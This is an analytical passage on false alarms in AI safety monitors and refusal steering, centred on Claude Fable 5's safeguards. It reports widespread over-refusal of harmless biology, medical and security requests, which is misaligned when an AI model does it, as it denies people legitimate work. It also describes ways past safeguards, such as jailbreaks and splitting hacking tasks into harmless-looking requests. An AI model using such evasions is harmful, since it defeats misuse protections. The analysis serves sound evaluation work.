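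Newer results suggest that models can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on biology questions. Most models answered the large majority of the harmless questions, even though answer rates for the dangerous ones varied by more than 90 percentage points across models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a care robot. The models refused 11.9% on average, and 44 of them refused less than 10%. The models that obeyed the fewest harmful instructions generally refused no more harmless ones than other models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were exceptions, refusing 33.5% and 25.9% of the harmless instructions.

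### False alarms in production

The best-known figure for a monitor on real traffic comes from the first Constitutional Classifiers study (Sharma et al., 2025), which found a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals of harmless queries. Anthropic reports that the classifiers also increased computing by 23.7% and reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

These figures give a rough ratio of needless refusals to attacks stopped. If a million queries included 100 attacks like those in the test, the classifiers would stop about 82 that would otherwise succeed and refuse about 3,800 harmless queries, or about 47 for each attack stopped. The true ratio depends on how common attacks are, which neither Anthropic's summary nor the later paper reports. It is also an average, and catching the last few attacks at a given threshold causes many more false alarms than catching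 the first few.

The extra computing is a different kind of cost, because it applies to every query, including the ones that the classifiers never flag.

Anthropic contrasts the 0.38% from the first study with the 0.05% refusal rate of its probe-based monitor, but most of that drop came from changes other than the probe, probably including where the researchers set the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues also tested three earlier monitors without probes, including their own version of the first design, and these refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic.

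The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, even though both had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues give no figures, so the difference could be small or large. A large difference would be easy to miss in the overall rate. If 2% of harmless requests were scientific, a monitor could use half of its 0.1% budget by flagging 2.5% of them, while flagging only 0.05% of other requests.

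This finding is compatible with the good results in *Any-Depth Alignment*. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested its probe on exam-style questions and compared it with general-purpose guardrails, whereas Anthropic compared its probe with classifiers it had trained for the same task.

### Steering with and without a gate

Steering can cause refusals as well as worse answers. Researchers subtract a model's average activations when it complies from its average activations when it refuses, or use a similar method, to get a refusal vector v. Adding the vector to the activations h,

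h′ = h + αv,

makes the model more likely to refuse, where α sets the strength of the push. With always-on steering, the system does this for every request. With gated steering, it does so only when a probe or similar test flags the request.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, a widely used gated method, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Its gate measures how closely the activations align with a direction associated with harmful prompts. They tested it on 450 harmful prompts and 500 everyday instructions. The refusal rates below are for three of their seven models, before and after gated steering.

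| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Always-on steering raised refusals of harmful requests and everyday instructions alike. The gated results look excellent, but these two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart. Lee and colleagues also chose the gate's threshold to maximise the F1 score, a detection measure that doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

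Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) later gave CAST harder tests in *PatchBench*. They started from 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or alarming words. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The table averages their results over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

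| Method | Harmful requests refused | Nearby harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 2% | 63.8% |
| Always-on steering | 90% | 48% | 47.3% |
| CAST | 73% | 20% | 62.5% |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% | 57.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% | 56.8% |

(AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push to how harmful a prompt appears. AlphaSteer learns a transformation that produces almost no push for harmless activations and a strong push towards refusal for harmful ones.)

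CAST keeps nearly all of the MMLU score but refuses a fifth of the nearby harmless prompts. The contrast is sharper on Llama 3.1 8B, where MMLU falls by 0.07 points and refusals of nearby harmless prompts rise by 26 points. An operator who checked only MMLU would conclude that the steering had no side effects. The true refusal rates may be slightly higher than in the table, because when Canesse and colleagues compared the automated grader with human judgements, it missed more refusals than it wrongly counted.

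*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison against seven types of jailbreak. The averages below cover three models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, and the unsteered models score 50%.

| Method | Jailbreaks stopped | Safe XSTest prompts not answered | GSM8K score | AlpacaEval score |
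|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31% | 9% | 85% | 50% |
| Always-on steering | 99.8% | 73% | 22% | 6% |
| CAST | 74% | 13% | 0% | 28% |
| AlphaSteer | 96% | 11% | 86% | 48% |

CAST scored zero on mathematics, even though its refusal rate on XSTest rose by only about four points. Sheng and colleagues attribute the mathematics score to the gate, which misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests. CAST's AlpacaEval score also fell from 50% to 28%, another loss that the XSTest result doesn't show.

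The two studies disagree about which method does more damage to general ability. AlphaSteer's developers found almost no loss in their tests, but Canesse and colleagues found that it lowered MMLU scores by seven points. CAST did far better on MMLU than on mathematics. The studies used different models and settings, and Canesse and colleagues note that these methods are sensitive to tuning. Operators should therefore test a steering method on their own models instead of relying on published scores.

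### False triggers or the push itself?

Gated steering affects only the requests that the gate flags, so its total damage to harmless requests is

share of harmless requests flagged × average damage per flagged request.

A better probe flags a smaller share of harmless requests but doesn't reduce the damage to each one it flags. Reducing that damage requires a gentler intervention, which doesn't change the share flagged. Always-on steering is equivalent to flagging every request, so testing it measures the damage from steering alone.

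Bosco and Srinivasan tested the same steering on the Falcon-Mamba model with and without their probe as a gate. Without steering, the model refused 12% of harmless XSTest prompts. Always-on steering raised this by 74 percentage points to 86%, while gated steering left it at 12%. Attack success rates were the same with and without the gate. For example, prefix-injection attacks, which try to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, succeeded 5% of the time under both, down from 98% without steering.

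But Bosco and Srinivasan had trained the probe not to flag this kind of prompt. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, where the probe flagged 21% of harmless requests, steering led to an over-refusal rate of 46.3%, almost as high as the 47.5% from refusing every flagged prompt. Assuming the model treated unflagged prompts the same way in both tests, the steered model refused about 94% of the harmless prompts that the probe flagged. When steering is meant to cause a refusal, a false alarm is about as bad for the user as an ordinary refusal.

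The same calculation gives an estimate of how often CAST's gate misfired in *PatchBench*. Always-on steering raised refusals of nearby harmless prompts by about 47 points, and CAST raised them by about 18. If CAST's steering did as much damage when active as always-on steering did, its gate flagged about 38% of those prompts. On MMLU, always-on steering lowered scores by 16.5 points and CAST by 1.3, which suggests that the gate flagged about 8% of the questions. These estimates are rough because Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods separately, so the steering strength may have differed.

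Misfiring alone can't explain CAST's score of zero on mathematics. With Sheng and colleagues' own refusal vector always on, Llama 3.1 still solved 65% of GSM8K problems. If CAST's steering had been equally mild, the model would have solved about that many even with the gate flagging every problem, so the steering must also have hurt the model's performance more on each flagged problem.

A stricter gate can make steering less effective. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to make models less toxic and found that a restrictive gate often prevented any steering, so increasing the steering strength had little effect. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST preserved the model's capabilities but reduced toxicity only slightly. On a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered MMLU scores and made the text less fluent.

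The alternative is to make each false alarm less harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards a refusal that also offers a constructive alternative, so a user with a harmless request should still get something useful.

If a monitor flags 0.05% of harmless requests, no general benchmark could detect the resulting loss of capability, because the average score would fall by at most 0.05% even if every flagged answer became worthless. To measure the loss, the operator has to compare the model's answers to the flagged requests with and without the intervention.

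### Interrupted tasks

A long task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, and each one can waste more work than in a short task. Suppose a flag stops an agent at step 15 of 20. If the system has saved the agent's progress, a successful retry repeats only that step. Otherwise, it repeats all 15. If the same request triggers the monitor every time, the agent never finishes, and the first 14 steps may have been wasted.

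In protein design, an agent may predict a structure, generate a backbone, design a sequence and run a simulation. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any of these steps ends the process. They cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every task in a protein-design benchmark for agents. The test doesn't show whether separate monitors or the models' own training caused the refusals.

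An operator could measure the effect of interruptions by running the same harmless tasks with the monitor on and off, then comparing how many the agent finishes and how much computing it uses. A refusal rate per request would not distinguish a pause from a failed project.

### Biologists, clinicians and security workers

Much of the harm from false alarms falls on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. In biology, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests, with each set describing the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly regulated organism. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. Two-thirds of the requests involved risky targets, so these are not false-alarm rates.

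A better measure is Youden's J, the refusal rate on the riskiest targets minus the rate on the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, but ranked seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% below that of earlier versions, though it refused no more of the riskiest requests, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones. However, J gives the two rates equal weight, so when harmful requests are rare, it treats missing one as much worse than refusing a harmless one. It also counts every refusal on the riskiest targets as correct, even though some legitimate researchers study toxins.

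Claude models refused much more often than the others, possibly because of a separate filter. Nearly all of their refusals had the same recorded reason. Changing the general instructions at the start of the conversation moved the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies.

About 18% of responses to requests about harmless human proteins left out substantive parts of the answer and added caveats. A simple count of refusals would record these partial answers as successes.

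*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on eight sets of biomedical questions. Claude Fable 5 refused between 8% and 99.4% of the questions in each of six sets. The other models, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5, refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the three sets below.

| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5 score, refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5 score on answered questions | GPT-5 score |
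|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

GPT-5 would be the better choice for a user who needs an answer to every MedQA question, although Fable 5 is at least as accurate when it answers. Refusing the hardest questions probably did not inflate Fable 5's accuracy on the MedQA questions it answered, because the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that it refused or got wrong. On the other two tests, more of the questions Fable 5 missed were hard for every model.

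The 99.4% refusal rate came from RareBench, where models must suggest likely diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. Okonkwo and colleagues retried the refused cases with a plainer prompt that left out the description of a specialist's clinical system, and Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them. If rephrasing doesn't work, a needless refusal leaves the user without an answer, as well as wasting the minute spent rephrasing. The researchers ran each question once through Anthropic's developer interface, without the fallback model that Anthropic describes, and couldn't determine what caused the refusals.

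Refusals were much rarer in other medical tests. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written from a clinician's point of view. Fable 5 refused three, all about neurodegeneration, and the other models refused none. *HealMed* (2026) asked medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu, so refusal rates can also vary by language. A single over-refusal rate for medicine would hide these differences.

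Security workers have a similar problem, because defending a network uses much of the same vocabulary as attacking one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) used 2,390 real examples from a national student cyber-defence competition. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. Models also refused more often when users said they were authorised to do the work. That may be a reasonable precaution, since an attacker can make the same claim, but it leaves honest users with no obvious way to correct a false alarm.

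### Complaints and lost work

Complaints can reveal problems that a test set misses, but they don't show how often false alarms occur. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 GitHub reports in April 2026 complaining that Claude had blocked harmless work. Users described trouble with ordinary software development, structural biology, cybersecurity teaching materials and prompts in Russian. Some said the system blocked their security work despite exemptions Anthropic had approved. These reports could represent all the affected users or a small fraction of thousands, and nobody had independently checked that each request was harmless.

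Refusal rates don't measure lost work. A 17% refusal rate on exam questions doesn't show how many hours a doctor would lose, or whether the doctor would switch to another model. An operator could learn more from its own records by checking how often users rephrase a refused request, whether the second attempt works, and whether people with repeated false alarms use the product less in the following month. It would need to compare the people with repeated false alarms to similar users who had no false alarms, because people who do sensitive work may differ in other ways.

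Until an operator has such data for its own product, it should at least average the cost of a false alarm over the people who get false alarms, not over all users. Suppose a needless refusal wastes 30 minutes of a scientist's time and one minute of anyone else's. If scientists are 1% of users, the average over all users is about 1.3 minutes. If they receive 60% of the false alarms, the average false alarm wastes about 18 minutes. An operator who used the lower figure would overestimate the cost ratio by a factor of about 14 and set the threshold too low.

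## The case for accepting many false alarms: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has argued unusually explicitly for accepting a monitor that stops many harmless requests. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it knew the model's safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, and it revised them three times in the next three months.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. At launch, flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8.

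The argument for accepting many false alarms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some misuse of the model would be catastrophic.
2. A false alarm costs little, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model.
3. Flagging requests that are probably harmless prevents dangerous misses.
4. Many false alarms are therefore worth accepting.

These probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Under the cost rule, too, the margin should be wide when a miss would be very harmful.

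Anthropic's launch announcement describes the classifiers as "separate AI systems", but the cybersecurity safeguards also use a probe. According to the launch system card, Anthropic modelled these safeguards on the probe-based cascade described earlier. Anthropic's account of the biology safeguards mentions no probe, so the biology results below are evidence about error budgets rather than probes.

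### The record from June to November

Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology queries when it launched on 9 June. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, so sessions about biology must have been a small share of the total. A biologist would have triggered them in close to 100% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch.

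On 12 June, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

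Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on 7 August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could then get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

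Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* predicted that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still redirected penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

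Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as still having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. By then, Anthropic had expanded the programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos.

### How much harm a block prevents

The claim that misuse could be catastrophic is strongest for biology. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. In one exercise, teams used the model to plan defences against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapons, but it was less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It rated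 the catastrophic risk from these new weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model.

Even a low risk of serious harm can outweigh many needless fallbacks. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions, every trigger is a false alarm, and each one wastes a minute. Users would then lose about 830 hours per million sessions. An early death that takes away forty years of life takes away about 350,000 hours, so preventing one such death per 420 million sessions would make up for the lost time.

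But similar arithmetic could justify triggering the monitor in half of all sessions if that prevented one death per 42 million sessions. Where the safety margin should end depends on how many more dangerous requests the monitor catches each time the margin widens, and we can't work that out from the size of a possible catastrophe.

The argument should also count only the harm that blocking prevents. Anthropic defends its strict biology safeguards partly by pointing to states that probably have weapons programmes. But Anthropic also writes in the launch system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights, which a wider margin would not prevent.

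In cybersecurity, the harm prevented depends on how much worse the fallback model is at the task. The launch system card gives results for Mythos 5 without safeguards and for Opus 4.8:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox bugs | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps completed towards exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Crashes found in open-source projects, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
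| Known vulnerabilities reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Switching to Opus 4.8 removes most of an attacker's ability to write Firefox exploits but very little of their ability to reproduce a known vulnerability. False alarms that trigger this fallback are therefore much easier to justify for exploit writing than for vulnerability reproduction.

Amazon's bypass mostly involved finding vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. By this account, the miss gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. It still made the model unavailable for nearly three weeks, so a miss can seriously hurt an operator even if it does no direct harm.

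Anthropic later drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that starts from the same comparison. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

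A miss can therefore become less harmful as other models improve, and the margin should shrink accordingly. By September, there was little reason to stop Fable 5.1 from looking for vulnerabilities in source code. In the open-source test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 produced a crash or better in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which was already generally available. But Mythos 5.1 was much better at writing exploits, producing a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

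### What a fallback costs

In Anthropic's apps, a user whose request triggers the safeguards gets an answer from Opus and a notice that the model has changed. For many questions, such as what a protein is, the user loses almost nothing because Opus can answer them.

Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to switch on the fallback or build one. By default, Anthropic blocks a flagged request on its main developer interface and returns a reason for the refusal. Until a fallback is in place, a false alarm is as disruptive as an ordinary refusal.

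False alarms also do little harm only if users are told about them, because, as with steering, users can't work around a false alarm they don't know about. At launch, Anthropic planned to degrade Fable 5's answers without notice when a request appeared to be about developing frontier language models. After a backlash, it switched to a visible fallback. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but intellectually consistent, and objects to the hidden one.

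Fallbacks can also lower performance on tasks unrelated to misuse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes this gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. Since the two models have identical weights, the safeguards are the most likely cause, although some of the difference could be chance. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, Fable 5.1 failed about one in twelve of the tasks it would have completed without them.

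For someone whose work resembles the test, that loss is much larger than a 5% session rate would suggest. In SecurityBrief US, a security practitioner describes 5% as Fable 5's false-positive rate and reports a much higher rate in tests with legitimate security prompts. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's figure covers all kinds of sessions and includes correct flags, while the practitioner tested the subject most likely to trigger the safeguards.

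False alarms also hinder outside researchers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a buyer who relied on that score would learn about Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

False alarms in cybersecurity can reduce security. If a needless fallback gives a defender a worse answer, a vulnerability may stay open longer. Estimates of the harm from false alarms should include this delay, which weakens the assumption that only misses are dangerous.

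Anthropic's answer is to give defenders the model's results without direct control of it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. This is a sensible way to help a company that wants its code checked, but it does less for a security researcher whose work involves exploring a system and following up on unexpected findings.

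Customers can also leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. This is one businessman's account, but a count of wasted minutes would not include customers lost this way.

### Whether a wider margin stops attackers

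A wider margin between an attack's score and the monitor's threshold should make attacks harder. Suppose a monitor flags scores above 3 and gives an undisguised attack a score of 5. A disguise that lowers the score by 2.5 gets the attack through. If the operator lowers the threshold to 2, the same disguise fails, and the attacker has to find one that lowers the score by at least 3.

Anthropic adds that a weak jailbreak may get an attacker help only with requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless, while dangerous requests remain blocked.

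Fable 5's launch results were strong. When Anthropic ran the Chrome exploit test, the model's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The first flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had already done some work. Nobody was trying to evade the monitor in this test. In an early version of the 400-call test described above, the automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

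This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the wider margin. Anthropic also built new classifiers for Fable 5, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. To measure the effect of the margin alone, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks against the same classifier at two thresholds.

Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute still found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to do several steps of malicious work, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

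A public competition was more reassuring. About 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. But the participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They also couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. In a smaller private competition on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

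Some attacks use only requests that look harmless, so no suspicious request has to get past the classifier. In tests of Fable 5.1, the security firm Trajectory Labs split hacking tasks into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as fixing a bug or explaining a type of vulnerability. Anthropic reports that the firm spent about 74 hours on the tests and sent over 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, the firm got useful pieces from Fable 5.1 without revealing the overall goal. Four of those sessions led to a working exploit, and in all four a weaker model did the critical part.

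A monitor that judges each request separately would have to block much of ordinary programming to stop this. Looking for patterns across requests is more promising. Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 partly for this purpose, but later let eligible business customers use the model without retention.

The Trajectory Labs result is less worrying because Anthropic expects weaker models to be able to produce similar exploits unaided. paddo makes a related point about Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, in which every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If an attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 could already provide, the safeguards have still served their main purpose.

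### A moved threshold, a better classifier or a new definition of harm

An operator can report fewer false alarms for three reasons. It may have raised the threshold, which also lets more attacks through. It may have built a better classifier, which can reduce both kinds of error. Or it may have decided that some requests it used to block are acceptable.

The way an operator reduces false alarms affects how many harmful exchanges the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor's scores for harmless and harmful exchanges follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their averages are 3 standard deviations apart. If the threshold is set to flag 5% of harmless exchanges, the monitor misses 9% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms by 85% would increase misses to about 29%. To make the same cut without missing more harmful exchanges, the operator would need a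 classifier whose average scores were 3.8 standard deviations apart.

Anthropic's August update probably combined all three changes. Anthropic shows the biology classifier's boundary moving to allow more harmless requests, and attributes this to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic also rewrote the rules in detail to exempt harmless uses. It says the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate for either version.

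The missing figure makes the 85% drop hard to interpret. If detection stayed the same, the earlier classifier had been blocking many requests for almost no extra protection. That would not make the launch decision wrong, because the better classifier didn't exist in June. If detection fell, the change gave users more access but reduced safety by an amount outsiders can't determine.

Anthropic has also described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said the drop was in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it said the drop was in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Only the first measure would include any dual-use requests that the new classifier had started to let through.

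The September figure has a similar problem. Anthropic describes the 60% as a fall both in false positives and in interventions per session. Suppose 40 of every 100 interventions had been for vulnerability discovery in source code. If the new policy ended all 40 and a better classifier cut the other 60 to 40, total interventions would fall by 60%. Interventions on requests that the policy change didn't affect would fall by only a third.

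Separate evidence suggests that the classifier itself raised fewer false alarms. Anthropic took cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did. Anthropic had never intended to block this kind of work, so a change in the definition of a false alarm is unlikely to explain the result.

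A higher threshold probably doesn't explain it, because Fable 5.1's safeguards caught essentially everything in Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity examples and held up about as well as Fable 5's against the automated attacker. Anthropic also writes that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable.

These results are the closest Anthropic has come to publishing a matching miss rate, but they have limits. A test that a classifier passes almost perfectly can't show whether a later version has become slightly worse against harder attacks. Some of the vulnerability-finding examples came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked out, so the sample may leave out the kinds of request that the probes miss. There was also less outside testing than before. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* links to a report that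 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, which had taken part in all its earlier pre-release evaluations.

A more informative report would compare the old and new classifiers on the same harmful and harmless exchanges, each labelled under both the old and new policies. Readers could then see how much of a change came from the classifier and how much from the policy.

### The alternative of a later release

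Anthropic says that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this his main reply to complaints about false alarms. He argues that users could not have had the model without the safeguards, so they would have gotten Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time.

This argument is strong for harmless users. A biologist who kept being sent back to Opus was no worse off than if Fable 5 had not come out, apart from the higher price, the data retention rule and the nuisance of being switched. Everyone else got a better model sooner. The strictest biology safeguards were in use for only about 40 days, not counting the suspension. Releasing the model also let Anthropic learn from real traffic which harmless requests its classifiers were flagging.

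The argument is weaker on safety. A delay would have kept the new model from attackers as well, whereas even a very wide margin lets some attacks through. Anyone who thinks a single miss could be catastrophic has a reason to accept false alarms, but an even stronger reason to wait. Releasing the model early makes sense only if the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and Anthropic's published miss rates are too incomplete for outsiders to check whether they do.

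By the end of November, Anthropic had decided it was better to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
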